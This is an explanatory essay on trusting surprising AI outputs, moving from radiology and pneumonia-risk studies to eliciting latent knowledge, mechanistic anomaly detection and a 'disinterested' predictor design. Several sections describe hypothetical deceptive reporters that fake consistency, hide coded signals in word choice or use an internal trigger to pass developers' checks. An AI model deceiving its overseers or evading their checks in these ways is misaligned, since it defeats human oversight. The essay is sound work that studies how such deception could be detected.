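| Radiologist's own probability | Evidence needed under Bayes' rule | Evidence needed with the estimated weights |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | none | none |
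| 20% | 4 to 1 | about 110 to 1 |
| 10% | 9 to 1 | about 1,700 to 1 |
| 5% | 19 to 1 | about 21,000 to 1 |

Because the weights apply to logarithms, a fixed discount on the logarithm becomes a rapidly growing discount on the odds. A radiologist who starts at 20% needs 27 times as much evidence as Bayes' rule requires, while one who starts at 5% needs more than 1,000 times as much. So a radiologist can become much harder to persuade without becoming more suspicious of the AI.

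These calculations use average weights, and individual radiologists varied. When fitting the model, the researchers treated every probability below 5% as 5%, so we cannot tell from their data how a doctor would respond to a diagnosis that seemed to have one chance in a million.

The AI helped radiologists who were unsure, but made them less accurate when they had been confident that an abnormality was absent. Their accuracy fell because they moved towards predictions that misled them, not because they rejected correct warnings. Ignoring the AI would have left their accuracy unchanged, so in these cases they would have done better to give its predictions less weight.

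All these comparisons depend on who decides what is correct. For each patient, five experienced chest radiologists examined the X-ray and the history, and an abnormality counted as present if the average of their probability estimates was above 50%. Agarwal and colleagues make a good case for this standard, since many chest conditions have no definitive test. But if the AI had detected a real abnormality through a sign unknown to medicine, and all five radiologists had thought the patient healthy, the study would have recorded an error by the AI.

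### Two years with the same system

Radiologists in the experiment had little time to learn when to trust the AI. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as their hospital system introduced an AI to detect pulmonary embolism, a blocked artery in the lung. The study covers more than 100,000 scans from ordinary practice.

The radiologists agreed with 84% of the AI's positive findings and 97% of its negative ones. Sound judgment could produce this difference, as could resistance to alarming news. Suppose 10% of scans show an embolism, and the AI detects 90% of these but raises a false alarm on 5% of the others. A third of its positive findings would then be wrong, compared with about 1% of its negative ones, so even a radiologist who never made a mistake would reject positive findings far more often.

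Radiologists at first rejected 30% of the AI's positive findings, but only 12% by the second year. They may have learned from later scans and patients' progress that the AI was often right, much as a listener can regain trust in a source by checking its other reports. They may also have become used to agreeing. Patient mortality did not change, which is reassuring, but many other things affect mortality, and it can't show whether a particular rejection was right.

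Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues also found that some radiologists in this hospital system rejected about half of the AI's positive findings, while others accepted nearly all of them. Unless they saw very different patients, acceptance depended partly on who read the scan, and the radiologists can't all have judged the AI equally well.

### Asthma and pneumonia

Experts are sometimes right not to act on a surprising output even though the pattern behind it is real. *Why Did the Robot Cross the Road?* (Taschdjian, 2020) recounts a case that Caruana and colleagues described in 2015. A model that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than those without it. Doctors would expect the opposite, because asthma makes it harder to breathe.

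The hospital's pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often, but this was because doctors had been sending them straight to intensive care for aggressive treatment, not because asthma protected them.

Suppose 10% of pneumonia patients without asthma die under ordinary care. Patients with asthma receive intensive care, and 5% of them die, but 20% would die under ordinary care. A model trained on the hospital's records would correctly rate the asthma patients as half as likely to die as the others. If doctors used this rating to decide who could safely go without intensive care, they would raise the asthma patients' risk of death from 5% to 20%.

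The model estimates which patients are likely to die under current treatment, but doctors deciding on treatment need to know who would die if they changed it. The low risk rating for asthma patients accurately reflects the records, but a doctor who dismissed it as a computer error would still be right to keep sending those patients to intensive care.

The doctors here understood a mechanism that the prediction left out, which is the reverse of the SmartVault problem. Taschdjian presents the case as an argument for explainable AI, since without an explanation doctors could easily dismiss the finding as an error. An explanation would have helped, and doctors would have readily believed it because they knew where they sent their patients. The case therefore does not test whether they would believe an explanation that relied on an unfamiliar cause.

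A good record may not be enough to justify trust. The medical model could have predicted thousands of deaths correctly and still have given dangerous advice about treatment, because none of those predictions tested what would happen if the treatment changed. AlphaGo's record was more relevant to move 37, because it came from games in which AlphaGo chose moves and those moves affected the result. A person who sees only a strange output from a successful system can't tell from its strangeness whether the system's record is relevant to it.

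### The rejections nobody checks

People remember move 37 because it turned out well, and the asthma case because someone worked out the reason for it. Such cases prove that an AI can be right when it surprises experts, and that experts can have good reason not to act on its judgment. But people selected these cases after learning the outcomes, so the cases can't show how often either happens.

Ordinary records can't show this either if nobody follows up the answers that experts reject. Suppose two hospitals each have an AI that issues 1,000 warnings that doctors find implausible. The doctors at each hospital investigate 100 and dismiss the other 900. All 900 dismissed warnings are false at the first hospital, but 300 of them are true at the second. If nobody checks the dismissed warnings against what later happens to the patients, the two hospitals can have identical records. Doctors at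 both could sincerely report that they had never known a dismissed warning to be right.

Agarwal and colleagues discuss a general form of this difficulty, known as the selective labels problem. Doctors order further tests mainly for patients they already suspect of being ill, so the true diagnosis is most likely to be missing for patients nobody suspected. The researchers asked five experts to assess every patient so that every case had a label, but this meant using expert opinion as the measure of truth.

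In a board game, a program can play a surprising move without anyone's approval, so the move gets tested. If AlphaGo had been advising a player who could overrule it, that player might well have rejected move 37 for a more normal move, and nobody would have had much reason to check whether move 37 was better.

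## Checks that do not depend on the answer seeming plausible

An expert who overrules a strange answer often never learns whether it was right. Finding out requires a test whose result doesn't depend on how plausible the answer sounds. The simplest is to record the forecasts and later compare them with what happened. Evaluators who were better informed, or who had learned some of the AI's concepts, would need such tests less often, but they could still be unaware of the one mechanism that matters.

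### Keeping score

Suppose an AI gives a machine a 2% chance of failing whenever a certain condition holds, while an evaluator who doesn't know the mechanism gives it 0.01%. A standard way to score them is to take the logarithm of the probability each gave to what happened. If the machine fails, the AI scores ln 0.02, or −3.9, and the evaluator scores ln 0.0001, or −9.2. If it doesn't fail, the AI scores −0.02 and the evaluator −0.0001. Forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe, so an AI gains nothing by moving its forecast towards what people expect.

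The gap between the two running totals is the logarithm of the odds by which the outcomes favour one forecaster over the other. If the AI is right about the 2%, the gap grows in its favour by this much per case, on average:

0.02 × ln(0.02 / 0.0001) + 0.98 × ln(0.98 / 0.9999) ≈ 0.086

Odds of 20 to 1 correspond to a gap of ln 20, or about 3.0. Dividing this by 0.086 gives about 35 independent cases. The number rises steeply for rarer events.

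| AI's forecast (correct) | Evaluator's forecast | Average gain per case | Cases needed for 20 to 1 | Chance of no event in that many cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.01% | 0.086 | about 35 | 49% |
| 0.1% | 0.001% | 0.0036 | about 830 | 44% |

If the condition arises once a week, 35 cases take eight months and 830 take sixteen years. The evidence also arrives unevenly, which the average does not show. The machine never fails in about half of all runs of 35 cases, and the record then favours the mistaken evaluator by about 2 to 1. A single failure in 35 cases would favour the AI by about 100 to 1.

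These odds measure only the new evidence. An evaluator who first thought the AI's figure a thousand times less credible than their own would need about 115 cases, on average, to reach odds of 20 to 1 in its favour.

Evaluators can shorten the wait by pooling different kinds of unlikely events, since events that a forecaster gives a 2% chance should happen about 2% of the time, whatever kind they are. But most of the pooled events may have familiar causes, and then a good score would be weak evidence that the AI forecasts strange events well. The pooled events also have to be independent, like the witnesses in Price's argument.

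### Scores from a doctored camera

Outcome scoring requires someone to know what happened, and the SmartVault's owner doesn't know after a memory attack. The AI gives the diamond a 2% chance of being safe, and the observers give it 50%. If the owner relies on the camera, they will record the diamond as safe. The AI then scores −3.9 and the observers −0.7, which favours the observers by 25 to 1. A second case raises this to 625 to 1, so the record favours the wrong answer more strongly each time the attack works.

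Evidence that the attack did not affect might later correct the record, but only after the diamond is gone. For example, the robber might try to sell it.

People can still score predictions of the camera picture, because everyone can see it. When X (the repeated access to one location in memory) is present, the AI predicts a 50% chance that the diamond will look safe, while the observers predict 2%. On average, two or three cases are enough to favour the AI's prediction by 20 to 1. But this score applies only to the predictor. The same predictor could be attached to a direct translator or a human simulator, and people could not tell from its score which one was answering their questions.

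### Two causes that avoid each other

The two reporters differ in how their answers fit together across many cases. Christiano and colleagues show this with the memory example in an appendix on "strange correlations".

In the AI's model, when X is present, tampering has a 49% chance and a successful defence has a 1% chance, independently of each other. A direct translator that reports on many such cases will therefore report a successful defence about 1% of the time, whether or not there was tampering.

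The human simulator instead takes the predictor's picture, which shows a safe-looking diamond about half the time, and reasons as the observers would. They consider either tampering or a successful defence enough to explain a safe-looking diamond, so once they accept one, they don't need the other. When the diamond looks safe, the human simulator therefore reports tampering about half the time, a successful defence about half the time, and hardly ever both.

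| What the reporter says happened when X is present | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering only | 48.5% | 24.6% |
| Successful defence only | 0.5% | 24.6% |
| Both | 0.5% | 0.25% |
| Neither, and the diamond does not look safe | 50.5% | 50.5% |

According to the human simulator, the vault stops the robber in 1% of the cases with tampering and in 33% of the cases without it. Two supposedly separate causes therefore appear negatively correlated. This correlation comes from how the observers reason backwards from the picture, not from anything in the vault.

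Christiano and colleagues give 0.5% as the human simulator's figure for "both", where the table has 0.25%. Their number seems to be the chance of both events given that the diamond looks safe, which is 0.0001 / 0.0199 in the observers' model. They get the overall chance of tampering by multiplying the observers' 50% by the AI's 50% chance of a safe-looking picture, which gives 25%. The same step turns 0.5% into about 0.25%. The correction slightly strengthens their argument, because 0.25% is further than 0.5% from the roughly 6% expected if two events with a 25% chance each were independent.

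Developers could penalise a reporter for producing this pattern. Nobody would have to understand transistors or believe that X leads to tampering, but people would have to notice X, which might take a lot of work. Developers also wouldn't have to wait for real attacks, because they can run the predictor on as many imagined cases as they like. About 42 cases with X would give 20-to-1 evidence that the human simulator's two causes are not independent.

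Real causes are often related. For example, the vault might have the resources to fight the robber or to tamper with the camera, but not both. Christiano and colleagues reply that the human simulator would still show a stronger negative correlation than the direct translator whenever people underestimate how often the diamond will look safe. If people overestimate it, the false correlation is positive. Developers can compare people's expectations with the predictor's forecasts to find out which error people make, and then penalise the corresponding correlation.

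### How a reporter could fake consistency

A bad reporter could also learn to pass this check. It would start with the human simulator's answers, look for pairs of causes whose correlation might expose it, and adjust the answers until the correlation disappeared.

In the memory example, the reporter could report tampering in 29% of cases, a successful defence in 29%, and both in 8%. The two causes would then look independent, and the diamond would look safe exactly as often as the predictor forecasts. But the reporter would still report a successful defence in 29% of cases, when the true figure is 1%.

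Christiano and colleagues note that such a reporter could look more consistent than an honest one if it introduced correlations in the opposite direction to those developers had learned to penalise. They say they have very little idea whether this is fatal to the approach.

Faking consistency might take more computation than telling the truth, which would push training toward honesty. Complexity theory gives some reason to hope so. A questioner who can examine two witnesses separately can verify far more than one who examines a single witness, because the witnesses' answers must match and neither knows what the other was asked. A reporter whose answers are checked for consistency across many inputs is in a similar position to the witnesses.

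But the faker may not need to consult the whole predictor. It only has to know in which direction people's beliefs are wrong, and a model slightly better than the human one might be enough. Christiano and colleagues imagine a human model of size N, an intermediate model of size 2N and a predictor a trillion times the size of the human model. Using the intermediate model many times would still take very little computation compared with translating from the predictor. They describe this argument as far from conclusive, and think some consistency check might still give honesty a large advantage.

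More basically, developers have to choose which human beliefs a reporter should be consistent with. The observers are right that tampering and defence are separate causes but wrong that X makes no difference to tampering, and a penalty for contradicting the false belief is larger for the direct translator, which is the honest reporter, than for the human simulator. The observers expect tampering 1% of the time and a successful defence 1% of the time. The direct translator reports 49% and 1%, and the human simulator about 25% and 25%. If the penalty is the sum of the squared differences from the observers' expectations, the direct translator's is about twice as large.

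Of all the accounts that match the predicted pictures, the human simulator's departs least from the observers' model, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 1.26, compared with 1.57 for the direct translator. Requiring answers to agree with human beliefs in general would therefore bring back the preference for familiar answers that the check was meant to avoid. The correlation check helps only because the belief it tests happens to be right, and evaluators may not know which of their beliefs are right.

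### What 197 proposals ran into

In January and February 2022, the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for methods of training an honest reporter. Its *ELK prize results* report 197 proposals, of which 32 won prizes and 24 received honourable mentions, for a total of $274,000. A prize meant that a proposal dealt with all the counterexamples the organisers had listed so far, not that the method worked. The organisers give counterexamples to all the main families of proposals, though not all of them were new.

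Several entrants wanted to reward reporters whose answers respond to what is really happening. The human simulator would not earn this reward because it gives the same answer in two cases with identical pictures, even if the diamond is safe in one and the camera is hacked in the other. The counterexample is a reporter that predicts which stories people would find plausible and picks one at random, using the predictor's internal state as its source of randomness. Its answers vary with the state of the world but give people no usable information. If people consider the two stories equally likely, this reporter will give different answers in half of all such pairs, and in half of those the answers will be swapped.

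A more refined proposal was to reward a reporter for being useful to another AI, for example by helping it guess the predictor's internal state. Random stories should be little help with that. But a reporter could hide a code in its choice of words, or in its answers to questions on which people have no opinion. Developers could remove variations in wording and avoid irrelevant questions, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. The reporter might still be able to signal through its answer to the most important question, whether tampering occurred, because people will accept either answer when tampering is plausible but unproven.

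Others proposed testing a reporter by changing the predictor's state. Developers would find the smallest change that turns the answer "the diamond is safe" into "the diamond is gone", run the predictor from there, and check whether the reporter's other answers still made sense. A reporter that only imitates a human could pass this test by using one small part of the predictor's state as a signal. It would normally answer as a human would, but it would treat an altered signal as an instruction to pretend the diamond is gone, and answer as a human imagining that would. Altering the signal is a smaller change than producing a realistic theft, so the search would choose it, and the reporter's other answers would all make sense.

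Machine-learning researchers often hope that a system that is honest early in training will stay honest, because small updates are enough to keep it so. Some entrants based a method on this hope, training a series of reporters for gradually more capable predictors and favouring small changes from each reporter to the next. The method runs into difficulty when a predictor acquires a second way of modelling the world, much as someone who had tracked gliders in the Game of Life might begin to track cells. An honest reporter would need a whole new translation for the second way, even while the predictor hardly used it. Adding a human simulator for the new part could be simpler, so the reporter might be honest about what the AI knew in the old way and dishonest about what it knew in the new one. Knowledge of an unfamiliar mechanism seems especially likely to be held in the new way.

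Training many reporters and keeping those whose answers agree doesn't solve the problem either, unless some of them are already honest. If training tends to produce human simulators, most of the reporters will give the same familiar answer.

The organisers applied a severe standard, rejecting a method if they could describe a possible world in which it failed. Several of their counterexamples assume that imitating people is much simpler or faster than translating. They said that the more elaborate forms of hidden signalling required an additional pessimistic assumption, and that they did not know whether the counterexample to another proposal was computationally feasible. The results therefore show how these checks could fail, but not how often they would.

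### Asking whether it happened for the usual reason

All these checks judge a reporter by its answers. Developers could instead look for a change inside the predictor. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* generalises an idea that its researchers had tried out on gliders. The idea is to check whether a prediction arises for the usual reason, without trying to identify the unusual reason if it doesn't.

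Developers begin with trusted cases in which the diamond appears on camera because it is in the room. They look in the model's internal computation for an explanation of why it predicts a diamond in those cases. For example, the model might represent light bouncing off an arrangement of atoms that stays the same from one frame to the next. If a robber swaps the diamond for a perfect fake between two frames, the model still predicts the same picture. But the arrangement of atoms has changed, so the usual explanation doesn't cover this case and the detector raises an alarm.

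Ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs, while mechanistic anomaly detection looks for unusual processing, which can occur even when the input looks ordinary. Arithmetic has an example of one result with two causes. If *n* is prime, then *xⁿ* − *x* is divisible by *n* for every whole number *x*. The same is true of 561, which is not prime (it is 3 × 11 × 17). A person would call 561 prime if they saw only that it passes this test, and not why. Mathematicians can efficiently distinguish such numbers from primes, but nobody knows whether two distinct causes of the same output can always be told apart efficiently.

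Rare events make it hard to define "usual". Even the trusted cases may include a few that came about in an odd way, so a full explanation of them might include tampering as a minor cause. Under the proposal, if developers can drop a cause from the explanation and still account for nearly all of the trusted cases, then a new case that depends on that cause counts as anomalous. This would catch a rare form of tampering, but also rare, harmless causes. If the diamond's normal appearance depended on a thousand different mechanisms, each responsible for 0.1% of cases, a detector that could drop any one of them might raise an alarm every time.

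Sometimes people want an outcome to happen for an unusual reason. If an AI designs the first drug that cures a certain cancer, no earlier patient recovered for that reason, so a detector that compares the reasons for recoveries with earlier ones would flag every success. People could instead ask whether the patient looks healthy on camera for the usual reason, which is that a healthy patient is standing in front of it. That question distinguishes the cure from a faked video, but people have to choose it carefully.

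### Tests on Alice and Bob

The research group EleutherAI tested the idea on "quirky" language models, which it trained to answer correctly when the prompt began with "Alice" and to use an unreliable rule of thumb when it began with "Bob". The researchers then trained detectors on only the Alice cases and tested whether they could pick out the Bob cases. A simple detector based on the model's internal activations had an average AUROC of 0.95. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen Bob case gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen Alice case, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

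However, the detector might have been responding only to the unfamiliar name. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, therefore made the task harder by using 16 names for people who answer like Alice and 16 for people who answer like Bob. They trained the detectors on easy questions with four of the Alice-like names, then tested them on hard questions with unseen names from both groups.

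One detector, which could also use unlabelled test cases, averaged 0.94 on Mistral 7B but only 0.79 on Llama 3.1 8B. On non-arithmetic tasks, average scores for Llama were all below 0.8, and many were close to chance. No detector worked across all the models and tasks.

The most relevant result comes from questions to which Alice and Bob give the same answer. Nobody could tell them apart by checking the answer, yet the detector scored 0.93 on Mistral and 0.81 on Llama. Mechanistic anomaly detection is supposed to find such differences, and the detector did so without any account of Bob's rule.

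It is less clear whether the detectors found mechanisms. Some measured how much changing one part of the network would affect the answer, which comes closer to identifying a reason for it. According to an earlier *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update*, such methods did not consistently beat simpler ones that only measured whether the activations looked unusual. EleutherAI also found that detection worked well when the model's internal states for Alice and Bob were far apart on average, and that they were closer together in Llama. Llama still clearly behaved in two different ways, so a model can change how it reaches its answers without its internal state changing much. The researchers called these results discouraging.

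Bob's answers were common in these tests, but the events that matter most are rare. Suppose a detector catches 86% of anomalies and wrongly flags 14% of normal cases. A score of 0.94 implies roughly these rates if the anomaly scores for normal and anomalous cases follow bell curves of the same width. Among a million answers with 100 anomalies, the detector would catch 86 anomalies and raise about 140,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 1,600 would be real. Someone would then have to investigate the alarms, and might well dismiss the real ones if they didn't know the mechanism.

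Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, report a newer method that can detect a wider range of anomalies: backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, inputs designed to fool a model, and inputs unlike those it learned from. It can also distinguish several anomalous mechanisms within one model. This would help with the glider problem, in which every unfamiliar cause produced the same warning. An evaluator could check a few alarms of one type thoroughly and apply the result to the rest of that type, but would still have to discover which types were dangerous.

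The theoretical side of the work has changed direction. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, a post by a former researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), recalls that it is always a little unclear what counts as a sufficient explanation of a model's behaviour. ARC hoped to make this concrete by using explanations to detect anomalies and to estimate the probability of very rare outputs. The post is part of a series, *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, which explains why its author became sceptical. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a later post by a current researcher, replies that older accounts leave out much of what is now central. ARC now hopes to detect structure as training adds it to a model and to use that structure to improve an estimator of the model's behaviour.

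### A predictor with nothing at stake

Another option is to design the AI so that approval never shapes its answers. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that estimates how likely statements are to be true. The system is called disinterested because its training never rewards it for the effects of its answers, including whether people like them, believe them or act on them.

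The design depends on how the system records its training data. It records most text as a communication act, such as "a guard wrote that the diamond is in the vault", with the source and date. The designers reserve a separate form, the plain statement "the diamond is in the vault", for direct measurements, proofs, the results of running programs, and hypotheses whose truth the system has to estimate. Whenever somebody asserts a claim, the system must consider that the claim is true as one possible explanation for the assertion.

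This treats the two reporters' answers as answers to different questions. People can ask how likely it is that the diamond is in the vault, and separately how likely an observer is to say it is. After a memory attack, an ideal version of the system would answer 2% to the first question and, for the second, predict that observers would be evenly divided. People could take the gap between those answers as a warning without understanding the attack. Recording that "the camera showed a diamond", rather than that "the diamond is in the vault", would also limit the damage from a doctored camera, because the first statement is true even when the second is false.

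The system might learn to treat "the diamond is in the vault" as meaning that people would agree it is. The labels alone can't prevent this, since a label means only what training makes it mean. Bengio and colleagues expect training to favour factual statements because one fact can explain many reports at once. If a hundred travellers describe walking on a frozen river, ice explains their accounts better than a hundred separate inventions would. Bengio and colleagues also expect the distinction between what is true and what people would agree with to extend to subjects with few direct measurements, because language builds new sentences from familiar parts. They present both ideas as assumptions that need testing, and they specify what the system for sorting text must achieve but don't supply a finished one.

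Their main theorem concerns large-scale danger. It puts a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

Here R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training error, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. If one predictor in a billion is dangerous at every level of error and training can multiply this by at most a thousand, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues do not measure either number, but they argue that R is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors or some very large ones, and that C is modest because training never rewards harmful effects.

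The kind of harm the theorem covers does not include a single wrong answer about a single diamond, or honest mistakes caused by too little data or computation. A system is honest in this sense if it tries to match the probabilities that its data support. If the data contain no trace of how memory access corrupts a camera, an honest system can give the same wrong answer as the observers.

The design deals with knowledge that the system can express as statements. To support an answer, the system proposes intermediate statements and estimates the probability of each. Training penalises inconsistent probabilities, which makes it harder to attach an appealing explanation to a conclusion reached another way. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this only partly solves the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, because a network could encode beliefs that never appear as statements.

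If the SmartVault system can't describe the effect in the transistors but can still report that the camera is unreliable, the owner has the warning that matters. It is worse if the network uses its knowledge of the attack to predict the picture but not to estimate whether "somebody has tampered with the camera" is true. The system would then predict the doctored picture correctly but give tampering too low a probability, and every step of its stated reasoning could look sound.
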